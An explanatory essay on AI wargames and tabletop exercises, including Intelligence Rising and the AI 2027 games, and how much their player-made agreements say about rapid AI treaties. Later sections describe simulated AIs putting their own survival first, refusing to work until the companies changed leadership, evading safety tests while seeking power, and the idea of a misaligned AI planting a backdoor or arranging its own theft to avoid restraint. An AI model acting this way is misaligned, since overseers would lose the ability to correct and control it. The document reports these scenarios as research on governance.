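# AI wargames and tabletop exercises: what they can and cannot tell us about rapid treaties

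## What is a tabletop exercise, and what would count as a rapid treaty?

In AI wargames and tabletop exercises, people play the roles of governments and AI companies during a crisis over advanced AI. Think tanks, universities and governments run them for officials, researchers, company staff and students, and a session usually lasts a few hours. In some sessions, the players representing the United States and China agree before the end to slow AI development or to share AI. People sometimes take this as a sign that a real treaty could come quickly.

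The players faced a crisis that real leaders might also face, decided that neither side gained from a race, and reached a deal by the end of the afternoon. States under the same pressure might manage something similar, but the exercise is limited evidence for this because "agreed" and "quickly" both mean something different for players than for governments.

### How an exercise works

A tabletop exercise (TTX) is a discussion led by a facilitator, usually lasting a few hours, in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to a scenario. Emergency planners use the format too, and *Exercise Descriptions*, guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic and a more advanced version. In the basic version, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced version, the facilitator changes the situation during play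 with prepared messages called injects, such as written notes, mock telephone calls or videos. In an AI exercise, an inject might be news that a rival laboratory has trained a much stronger model, or that someone has stolen one.

A wargame is any exercise in which human decisions change a simulated conflict or rivalry, which need not be a war. The term includes tabletop exercises with opposing or interacting players. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses a working definition in which players' decisions shape events and those events shape their next decisions. Under the definition in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, people make decisions, meet some friction (an opponent, a shortage, a negotiation with a party that wants something else) and then respond to the consequences. A planning discussion in which the group's choices have no consequences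 does not meet the NATO definition.

Games also differ in scale. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. A decision game takes an hour or two. Players answer questions about a prompt and explain their reasons, often without affecting the story. A full-scale wargame can run for more than a week and take a year or more to prepare. Longer games give more detailed information but take up much more of experts' time.

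Adjudication means deciding what the players' moves lead to. Organisers can use dice, a table of rules, a computer model, a consensus among the players or an expert's judgement. Large wargames often have a separate group of adjudicators, called a white cell. In a tabletop exercise, one person can both adjudicate and run the session, which gives that person a good deal of influence over the story. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player" and advises as light a touch as possible.

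An exercise might have four teams, representing the United States, China and two AI companies. The facilitator opens a turn with a briefing that covers the date in the story, what the best AI systems can do, and what each team knows that the others do not. The facilitator then introduces an inject, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that nobody admits to owning. The teams confer in private, send people to bargain with other teams, and write down their moves. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, each team commits to its moves before it learns what the others have chosen, and it may keep some of them secret. The facilitator then works out how the moves interact, announces the public results, settles the secret ones in private, and moves the story to the next turn.

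Suppose the American team offers to stop its largest training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) if China does the same, and the Chinese team accepts. The facilitator finds the deal plausible and announces it. This may take twenty minutes from the first offer, and nobody has to write down how large a training run must be for the deal to cover it.

### What policy games are for

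Designers build games for different ends, and the end limits what a result can be evidence of. The broadest division is between games that give the players experience and games that give an organisation information. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes the advice of Francis McHugh, who wrote a manual for the US Naval War College in 1966, to point a game at only one of the two. Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in policy games at RAND, an American research institute, divided games that inform policy into four types in 2020. In the summary that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, with examples here from treaty-making, they are these:

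- A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. It could reveal, say, that arms-control veterans expect trouble over inspections while engineers expect it over definitions.
- An alternative conditions game compares decisions across different settings, for instance the same AI crisis with and without a hotline between the two capitals.
- An innovation game looks for options that break with the status quo, such as an inspection scheme that no government has yet proposed.
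- An evaluation game judges what the players do against a standard, for instance whether officials followed the emergency plan that their government already has.

The case for innovation games is perhaps the most intuitive. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong of RAND paraphrases the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. A game can bring such things to players' attention.

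None of the four purposes is forecasting. A forecast assigns a probability to an event and can later be scored against what happened. An innovation game may produce a workable treaty that neither government wants to sign. An alternative conditions game may show that a hotline made agreement more common among its players, but not how common agreement would be among presidents. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that a game can illustrate that an outcome is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, although repeated games with different players and starting conditions allow firmer conclusions. The Hoover Institution, which runs an archive of wargames, sees the main value of a game as explaining why and how its players reached an outcome.

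Some practitioners see the method as closer to foresight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite earlier work that found games to be among the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures. They designed Intelligence Rising mainly to teach, but they also consider it useful for exploring plausible futures. Their claim is about the range of what could happen, and a rapid treaty can fall within that range and still be unlikely.

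Training games are different again, because they are meant to change the players. Players practise a decision, get a feel for the other side's constraints, or meet a risk they had not thought about. Bartels, in an essay on games in military education, praises role-playing as a way for experienced people to learn from one another, but warns that play can deeply reinforce incorrect lessons. She recommends activities after the game to catch them. In a treaty game, a player who has personally talked "Beijing" into a pause may remember it for years, and the memory would be equally strong whether or not the real Beijing would have listened.

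### From political gaming to AI exercises

A Prussian officer named von Reiswitz and his son devised the Kriegsspiel, the ancestor of the modern wargame, in the 1820s. The political game followed about a century later. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) described it as an attempt to simulate how states interact by having individuals play governments. According to Bloomfield, German officers held such games every year in the early 1930s, and included politicians, business people and the propaganda ministry. One game dealt with how to handle Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations.

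RAND brought the method into American foreign policy research. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) reported that RAND's Social Science Division had been developing the procedure for five years. The experimenters began by trying to give numerical values to political and economic factors. According to Bloomfield, they soon stopped because they concluded that formal scoring oversimplified the world and confused the assessment of strategy. Instead, a team of umpires ruled on whether each written move was plausible before the players could carry it out, and a second team, called "nature", introduced new crises when play slowed. A facilitator now does both jobs, approving moves and reading out new events, known as injects.

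In 1958 Bloomfield and his colleagues at MIT ran a three-day game at Endicott House for ten teams of senior scholars and officials. Its scenario opened with a coup against the communist government in Poland. He came away enthusiastic about such games but cautious about their uses. He thought their clearest successes were in teaching. Goldhamer and Speier claimed that games were also useful for testing a strategy before it is used in the real world and for finding problems for further research. Bloomfield allowed for such uses, but he called using games to predict the future "the ultimate temerity". He doubted that designers could anticipate every variable in a human situation, and doubted even more that Americans, however dramatic their acting, would react as people from very different political cultures do.

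Games about advanced AI came roughly sixty years later. In July 2017 researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out an unstructured role-play on AI strategy, which grew into Intelligence Rising. At RAND, Wong worked on a game set in a future in which China dominates its region and every side has autonomous weapons. She told RAND that the machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. More recently RAND has built a series of two-hour tabletops about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In a description for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about thirteen players a session. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months while an American company claims to have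 reached it already. The series' stated goal, "not prediction but preparedness", is similar to Bloomfield's.

The roles in these exercises have changed more than the method. At Endicott House, whole teams represented groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because the organisers expected the crisis to reach the United Nations. The first structured version of Intelligence Rising had four teams, two for states and two for technology companies.

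### The stages of a treaty

An agreement between governments has to pass through several stages, and it can fail at any of them. The table shows each stage and what would typically represent it in a short exercise.

| Stage | What governments do | What may stand for it in a short exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Leaders announce a shared aim, with no legal force | Two teams tell the facilitator that they agree |
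| Negotiated text | Officials settle limits, definitions, inspection rules and exit terms | A few lines on a card or a slide |
| Signature | An authorised representative signs the final text | Players sign the card or shake hands |
| Ratification | Each state formally consents to be bound | Often nothing |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind once its own conditions hold | The next turn opens with the treaty in place |
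| Verification | The parties check one another's conduct | The facilitator rules on whether cheating comes to light |
| Continued compliance | The parties keep to the terms for years, through changes of government | Later turns, if time remains |

States can agree on a declaration quickly because it commits them to little. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023 without taking on any legal duty to slow AI development. Signing a treaty is a larger step, but it is often less binding than it looks. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international code on the subject, a signature binds a state at once only if the parties intend it to. Otherwise, the state has a weaker duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it considers whether to ratify.

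Ratification then requires approval from people who did not take part in the negotiations. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. American presidents can also make binding executive agreements without that Senate vote, which is quicker but only works for some agreements. A treaty can stall even after many states have signed it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

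When an account of a game mentions an "agreement", it usually means something in the first three rows of the table, and most often the first. Small teams make this likely. Teams in Intelligence Rising most often had two or three members, which leaves nobody on the United States team to play a reluctant Senate. In teaching games, Bloomfield thought it very useful to split the American team so that some players spoke for Congress and public opinion, which would let them block ratification. Without such a split, a facilitator who opens the next turn with the treaty in force has assumed ratification, and the game provides no evidence about whether the United States would ratify the treaty.

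Compliance is a partial exception. If play continues for several turns after a deal and teams can make secret moves, the players decide whether to keep their word. The game can then record defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. The facilitator still usually decides whether the other side finds out.

A rapid treaty is a binding agreement between rival powers, negotiated and signed within about a year of the event that prompted it. A joint statement issued a week after a crisis does not count because it isn't binding. The time limit applies to signing, so an agreement that two governments sign after ten months and ratify two years later is still a rapid treaty, though it may restrain them very little until it is ratified. The one-year limit is a convention with no legal standing, and it is much longer than the afternoon a tabletop exercise might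 take.

### Three clocks

Speed also needs a careful definition, because it can refer to three kinds of time. Table time is the hours that players spend in the room. Scenario time is the months or years that pass in the story. Real calendar time is the time that actual governments would need, and only this matters for forecasting a rapid treaty.

The designer chooses how much scenario time passes in each turn. Bloomfield noted that an hour of play can stand for a week or a month, with the umpire explaining what happened in between, and that players can also go over a single crucial day repeatedly. The UK Ministry of Defence considers some passage of time in the story necessary because players must face the consequences of their decisions.

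That choice can make the same agreement look fast or slow. Suppose a three-hour session has six turns, each standing for six months. If a crisis comes at the start of the second turn and the teams agree at the end of the fourth, they have spent an hour and a half at the table, but eighteen months have passed in the story, which is too long for a rapid treaty. If they agree within the turn in which the crisis comes, the deal takes at most six months and looks quick, but the designer chose that six-month limit. The same conversation would produce a pact within days if each turn stood for a week, and if each stood for two years, it could not show whether the agreement took one year or two. Hours of talk at the table can also cover only a few days in the story. Bloomfield recalled student games about Berlin that centred on "rather interminable" meetings of foreign ministers.

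Neither of these clocks measures how long a real treaty would take. Real negotiators wait for instructions, send drafts home, where other ministries may object, and argue over technical annexes. Legislatures then have to consider the treaty. A report that two teams had a treaty by four o'clock gives a table time. To turn it into a date, someone has to use information from outside the game to estimate how long each later stage would take.

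Bloomfield saw the compression at Endicott House, where every government was in the same building. Foreign ministers walked in and out of one another's offices and carried on several negotiations in a short time. He thought that too small a space sped up information and made realistic consultation difficult. He saw a similar fault in very efficient message-carrying, because real decision-makers have to put up with delays. For games built around an international conference, his remedy was to set up each government's headquarters apart from the conference, so that negotiators had to consult their own side and get instructions before continuing.

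## What happened to agreements in 43 games of Intelligence Rising?

Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-plays at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017, has probably the fullest published account of what happens to AI agreements in games. Its facilitators drew on 43 games and reported that players made few agreements to slow the most advanced AI or develop it jointly, and that somebody often broke the ones they made. This counts against the idea that AI games tend to produce optimistic treaties. But the facilitators did not publish a count of the agreements, and the game's scoring gives teams a reason to avoid or break them.

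### How the game works

The standard game has four teams: the US and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Players play political leaders and company executives. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, a session lasts about four hours and each turn covers two years of the story, so a game often spans ten to fourteen years. The players' introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow about half an hour for each turn.

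Each turn, a team may take two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, such as a new regulation, a cyberattack or a campaign to recruit foreign researchers. Under the rules in the slides, at least one of the two must be public. Talking to other teams does not use up an action, but carrying out an agreement may. A team that has used both actions may be unable to respond to a surprise until the next turn.

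Teams also assign their researchers ("talent"), openly or in secret, to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. The tree has two branches, one for language and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to AGI or to comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised systems that together could do similar work. The designers call either outcome radically transformative AI (RTAI).

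Four scores measure each team's power: hard power (military force), soft power (influence and persuasion), cyber power and budget. All teams share a fifth score, global stability, which starts at seven out of ten. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it drops to two or three by the fourth turn, mainly because AI products caused problems that nobody dealt with or because the United States and China acted against each other.

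According to the slides, a team wins if it leads every other team by three points in one kind of power for a full turn, or if it develops RTAI safely. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

The teams can all lose together, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But a treaty that slows AI blocks only one of the two routes to victory, so a team can keep to the treaty and still try to win by building up cyber power. The slides list no victory that all the teams can share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that in practice one team's gain is another's loss.

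The facilitator settles uncertain actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, an action with three dice succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. A further roll decides whether RTAI is safe. When more than one team develops it on the last turn, each team rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone. If two teams each have an 80 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance of a good ending is 64 per cent.

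Dice rolls can also represent domestic politics. The United States holds an election every second turn, decided by a roll that is adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may call for a roll to represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge. So a facilitator can make a treaty harder to ratify even when nobody plays the Senate, but whether this happens to a particular treaty depends largely on the facilitator's judgement.

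### Where the evidence comes from

The study covers almost 200 hours of games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the games, sometimes together. All three helped create Intelligence Rising and co-wrote the study. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, ran none of the games and led the process that collected the others' conclusions.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements between states or companies. They completed the form for 17 of the 43 games, and had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave the three facilitators their own old forms as a reminder, and each then listed his answers to three broad questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI's impact over the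 next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how his own views had changed. The facilitators then grouped the answers on a shared online board.

The findings are therefore what three experienced people agreed they remembered. For most of the games they had no form to check their memory against, and a game that ends in a cyberwar is probably easier to remember than one in which a modest agreement held. The facilitators had also been swapping lessons for years. They acknowledge that their reflections are not independent of one another, and that as designers and facilitators they push the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. The game's teaching purpose may have added to this, because CSER's first stated aim for it is to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, and a hurried deal that collapses serves that aim well.

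None of the three questions asked how often teams reached agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide a table of recurring trends and a list of all 43 games with dates, client types and locations, but they don't tabulate how many games produced an agreement, or what each agreement covered, how long it took and how it ended. "Few" could mean four games out of 43 or twice as many. The paper does report that in about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan. A similar figure for agreements would be useful, and the 17 forms might yield a partial one.

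The study of 43 games leaves out those that used the "policy tree", a 2023 addition that draws on research into how to govern advanced AI. Players in those games had more help in thinking of terms, so they may have reached more agreements. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the British charity that took over the game in 2022, reported in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) that about 50 games had been played in total by April 2024.

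Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and those had 20 to 60 players. The other 38 were for existing groups, including 22 for university courses, other training programmes, academic groups or student groups. At least 39 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Government teams are not listed as a category of client, though three games are listed as "other". Technology Strategy Roleplay names government AI policy teams among its clients, so some officials have played the game, but the 43 games are mainly evidence about students and AI specialists.

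Most players were American or European, and the facilitators noticed that many of them were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. When "China" accepted or refused a deal, a Western player had usually made the decision based on their idea of what Beijing would want. Players tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. If that portrayal is too generous, the games may make Beijing look more willing to negotiate over safety than it would be.

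### Few agreements and late negotiations

The table of trends describes defections as common in "the few games with an agreement to slow/jointly develop RTAI". Negotiations were more frequent than agreements. Typically, the United States and China raced, often through their companies, and began to negotiate near the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these talks usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. When teams hurriedly drafted an agreement, someone often defected, and teams spent the last minutes of the session on cyberattacks or military conflict. The facilitators saw races end in such talks more often when they thought players portrayed the two countries' leaders realistically.

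A rapid treaty would be a similar bargain, in which rivals recognise a danger late and try to agree quickly on how to handle it. These talks usually failed, which is evidence against the hopeful reading of AI games, but only weak evidence, because the players had perhaps half an hour for a turn that represented two years.

The facilitators thought players had the best chance of a good outcome if they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and eventually concluded treaties with rigorous verification. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports a similar pattern in a small number of games with an early structured version. Agreements came more easily in those games if cooperation began early and kept expanding, if players were inclined to help one another, or if they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion.

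A common threat helped in the early games, but the approach of RTAI often led to failed talks in the later ones, probably because the threat in the final turn was no longer common. One team was about to win and the others to lose, so they disagreed about whether the technology was dangerous to everybody or only to the losing teams. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI.

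The study also reports that coordination between states often led to better outcomes, as did pausing AI development before AGI or comprehensive AI services, although the facilitators describe such caution as perhaps less realistic. Yet no team in the 43 games delayed deploying a finished RTAI system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Holding back a finished system means giving up a chance to win immediately, which is a bigger sacrifice than the progress a team loses by pausing earlier.

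The study's abstract also lists the emergence of international agreements as a recurring theme, which is hard to reconcile with "few" unless that theme includes lesser deals. For example, companies sometimes coordinated their safety research, and governments and laboratories pooled their cyber defences.

The facilitators did come away with ideas about what a treaty would have to contain. A state that is losing the race may fear that the winner will dominate it permanently, and may attack before that can happen. The facilitators therefore think that the powers would often need to guarantee one another's autonomy in a world with RTAI. But whichever power built RTAI first could break that promise. To make it believable, the parties would have to build technical safeguards into their AI systems and let others verify them. The facilitators note that governments have never cooperated to this degree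 on such sensitive technology. This result is useful because it gives treaty designers a specific problem to solve, whatever the chances of a treaty.

Other states also could no longer rely on earlier agreements when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, though the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, Gruetzemacher said that race conditions in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Real treaties face this risk too, but the game may exaggerate it. The facilitators found that even American players were bad at switching quickly between presidents of different parties, and some of the abrupt reversals may have come from players trying to make the change of character visible.

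### The defection check

When teams agree on an AI treaty, the facilitator can apply an optional rule called the defection check. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicates how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort went into verification when the teams made the treaty.

Suppose that the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent have agreed to stop their largest training runs, after spending nearly all their time negotiating the limit and very little on inspections. The facilitator tells each team that cheating would be easy, and each team privately answers whether it will cheat. A team that had insisted on inspectors in every large data centre would have made cheating harder for its rivals and itself.

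Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the check usually finds at least one defection, by a team with significant AI research resources. They do not report how many times facilitators used it, but the number must be small, because the check applies only after a treaty and few games had one.

The more parties a treaty has, the more likely it also is that at least one will defect. If each of four parties independently had a 75 per cent chance of complying, all four would comply only about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴), and the facilitator would find at least one defection in the other 68 per cent of cases. With only two parties, there would be at least one defection in 44 per cent of cases. So the finding is compatible with most teams keeping their word. Even then, a single defector with enough researchers could reach RTAI while the others wait.

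The check may also prompt some of the cheating it detects. In ordinary play, a team has to think of breaking a treaty and then work out how to do it with its secret moves. The check presents everyone with the choice. If it comes near the end of the session, a team that cheats has few turns left to face the consequences.

Players deceived one another without needing a special rule for it. In most games, teams used underhand methods in private and criticised others for them in public. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing it. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. The reliability of the American team's promises therefore depended on its control over a separate group of players, who had their own way of winning.

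### The Singapore Agreement

One game shows in detail how this could happen. Gruetzemacher ran it online for people connected with an AI safety training programme. Two played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. He and one player from each team except Tencent wrote accounts soon afterwards. The game is probably one of the 43, since the published list includes two unpaid online games that he ran for training groups, in February 2021 and March 2022.

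The American team wanted an institution that would speed up safety research and hold back capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. The first version was only a pledge to publish safety results. It grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the teams did most of the negotiating. Under the agreement, the United States would police capabilities research at Alphabet, China would police it at Tencent, and safety research would be public.

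According to the game master, the early agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no assured means of oversight. It also bound only the companies at the table. The American player whose account survives had believed it would stop the race, but at the end of the turn it became clear that companies outside the players' control, such as OpenAI and Sony, would continue. Tencent and Alphabet then used their soft power to press other firms to stop, but some continued.

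The gap came partly from the design of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list as a limitation that only big firms have teams and start-ups enter the story only as outside shocks, although start-ups have been leading much of the most innovative work. A real treaty could have the same gap, but a government would have lawyers and technical staff to check which companies the text covered. In the game, two people had to do this while also running a superpower.

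The agreement also lost a clause during drafting. The Americans' first draft included a promise by China not to hack, which would have cost China a point of cyber power. After a conversation with Alphabet, the American player asked the China player to post an amended version quickly, and that version left out the hacking clause. The American player had to sign immediately to complete the agreement that turn and did not notice the omission. The China player later wrote that they had neglected to copy the line and gave this as an example of being sneaky, but said they had not foreseen how much it would matter. China did make one real concession, giving up some cyber power so that it could monitor Tencent. But without the hacking clause, it could keep building up its remaining cyber power without breaking the agreement.

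China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. China's lead then grew towards the margin it needed to win the game, and a treaty on AI research did not prevent this. The American player suggested defecting from the treaty, and the United States privately agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons. That research would have breached the treaty but might have kept China from winning.

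Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step on the way to AGI. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it had better be the company with the most talent and the most safety research. The player had wanted to do this in secret but misunderstood how secret moves worked, so the other teams saw the breach without any inspection or monitoring. The game master thought it unrealistic for a company to violate such an agreement and openly disclose it.

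China responded with a military strike on Alphabet and a much larger cyberattack, meant to damage the company's servers and block an American response. The China player said the original idea was an anonymous cyberattack, and that military force became an option when the game master mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone it. The American player remembered the collapse as taking about ten minutes. For two of those minutes, the United States had used both its actions but could perhaps still have asked to stop Alphabet by force, but the idea came too late.

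Later in the game, the Americans tried to join a Chinese-led coalition but failed a dice roll that represented Congress. The United States then attacked China with nuclear weapons, according to the game master. China survived, spent years testing its own system and deployed it safely after a successful roll of a ten-sided die.

The accounts differ on how long the agreement took. The game master wrote that the American effort stretched over six years before all the major actors agreed. The American player recalled that the four teams had signed by the second or third turn, which is four to six years into the game at two years a turn. These two accounts are consistent if the six years include the early pledge to publish safety research. The Alphabet player's account is harder to reconcile with them, because in it the negotiations seem to begin in about the third turn and the teams fill in more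 details without signing. That player wrote a few days later, using notes and the chat history, and warned that some events might be in the wrong order.

By the game master's count, the agreement took far too long to be a rapid treaty, although three turns take only about an hour and a half to play. The accounts also don't link it to any single crisis.

The accounts also differ about who broke the agreement. In the game master's summary, Alphabet violated it unilaterally. The American and Alphabet players both say the United States had given Alphabet permission beforehand, though the American player insisted that this covered only cyber weapons. The wider study relies on what facilitators remembered and wrote down, so if other games had private deals like this one, the facilitators may have misjudged who defected in those too.

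### Real governments or idealists?

The American player was unsure afterwards what the role had been. The character was supposed to be part of a plausible administration under Kamala Harris, but the player had alternated between that and acting like an altruist in the White House. The player was keen to cooperate early on because they personally liked cooperation, although nothing in the scoring rewarded it. They wanted a version of the game with a victory that everyone could share.

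The China player had counted on this. The player expected the others to be kind people who would want a happy ending even while playing hard-headed politicians, and had asked to play China to outmanoeuvre the United States and teach a lesson about trusting ruthless partners. Having played before also helped, which the player admitted was a little unfair. The player thought China's conduct in the game roughly matched its real diplomacy but was too calculated, because real Chinese officials probably care more about keeping their positions at home.

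So the American offer came largely from people who liked cooperation, and the Chinese double-dealing came partly from someone who wanted to show them its dangers. We learn little from either about the two governments. The facilitators noticed a milder version of this across the 43 games. In almost every one, at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators thought could reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

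Players with such sympathies ought to agree more readily than real leaders would, which makes the small number of agreements more surprising. But the scoring discourages agreement by rewarding a team for winning alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no comparison that would separate the two effects. The American player's proposal suggests a way to make one. Researchers could run the same scenario with similar players, half under the present rules and half with a shared victory, and compare the number of treaties.

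## What happens when a game assumes leaders who want a treaty?

The American player in the Singapore game wanted to cooperate even though the rules didn't reward it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, has run games in which the organisers write that willingness into a role before play begins, by making one government alarmed about AI and competent enough to act on its alarm. The players reached an international pause in a game where that government was American, but not in one where it was Chinese.

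### How the exercise works

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run its exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It opens in April 2027 of the project's scenario *AI 2027*, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than the best humans and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they think their scenario is close to a robust prediction only up to that point. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves.

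Other groups run the game too. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertised a session whose scenario starts in January 2028, with roles for the US government, China, the leaders and the safety team of an AI company, the press and public, and the AIs. Players are supposed to act as their characters realistically would. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months of game time.

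At that pace, any agreement the players reach in the first four turns comes within a year of the opening crisis. Almost any treaty in this game would therefore count as rapid, simply because the turns are much shorter than those of Intelligence Rising.

One player takes the role of the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the researcher Steven Adler describes playing this role at a table of about a dozen people, one of whom represented the entire AI safety community. He rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

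The AI player can also slow AI development without any treaty. In one session the AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the American AI would not work on further advances until people it trusted ran the AI companies. Anyone counting slowdowns would have to separate these cases from those reached through diplomacy.

The AI Futures Project has not published a count of how its games end, only a description. It says that most games end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cyberattacks always happen, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. The project does not mention treaties or pauses. If most games reach superintelligence, a lasting pause is probably unusual, but players may have made deals that broke down first, or agreed to build the technology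 together.

Outsiders also know little about the rules. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), the team looked for a developer to build a version in which language models could play the other characters. A reader interested in the job replied that the website had "precious little mechanical information". An outsider would want to know how often the dice produce a friendly AI, since that could decide how a game ends whatever the governments do.

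### How the games fed into *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. The writers worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. This produced the "race" ending. They added the "slowdown" ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

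The hopeful branch was written because the authors wanted one, so it is weaker evidence of what they expected. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two. It says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles", but acknowledges that AI 2027's authors did not intend that ending to be realistic.

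A reader asked why the misaligned AI in the slowdown ending (one whose goals conflict with its makers') does so little to protect itself before the company restrains it. It could, for example, have planted a backdoor in the company's network or let a competitor steal a copy of it. One author thought this was the best objection the team had received. He replied that none of this had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

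That is a fair reason for doubt, because a move that no player tried may still be obvious to a more capable opponent. Adler thought all his plans were probably worse than what a real superintelligence could devise.

### Two alarmed governments

One player described taking part in both of the games with an alarmed government. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player would expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

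In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one, and it would accept neither the risk of human extinction nor American dominance through AI. The companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily.

The player blamed China's failure on weak leverage. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. Even if China led on safety and spent everything it had on closing the gap in computing power, it could still have nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried. China also had little time, because the scenario started about nine months before superintelligence.

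Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, agreed that China's position was rough but thought it could have played more boldly. He wanted to replay the game to see whether China could win by pressing harder for a deal early on.

Besides which government was alarmed, the games could differ in the AI's goals, which are drawn at random. In Optimal China, the AI strongly sought power within some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided. The player did not record what the AI wanted in the first game, so a luckier draw may explain part of the better result. The AIs in these games are also very persuasive, and the player was unsure that real ones would be.

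### What each side gets without a deal

The player's explanation draws on negotiation theory, in which each side compares an offer with what it can expect if the talks fail, known as its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race and China would probably lose it, with both facing the same risk that AI takes over.

An example with invented numbers shows why this favours an alarmed America over an alarmed China. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points. If the two countries race and avoid disaster, the United States gets 90 and China gets 10. A race has a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and a pause cuts that chance to 10 per cent.

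An American president who believes these figures expects 63 points from a race (0.7 × 90). A pause that leaves the United States with 70 points has the same expected value (0.9 × 70), so the president gains from any deal that leaves it with more. China expects 7 points from a race, so it gains from any deal that gives it 8 or more. Any Chinese share from 8 up to nearly 30 therefore leaves both better off, and the president can open with a low offer.

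Now suppose the president sees no danger. The race looks worth the full 90 points, so the United States will not accept less than 90 under a deal. An alarmed China still wants about 8. That leaves 2 points to bargain over, but a pause also delays the benefits and brings in foreign inspectors. If the president counts those drawbacks as 3 points, there is no deal both will sign.

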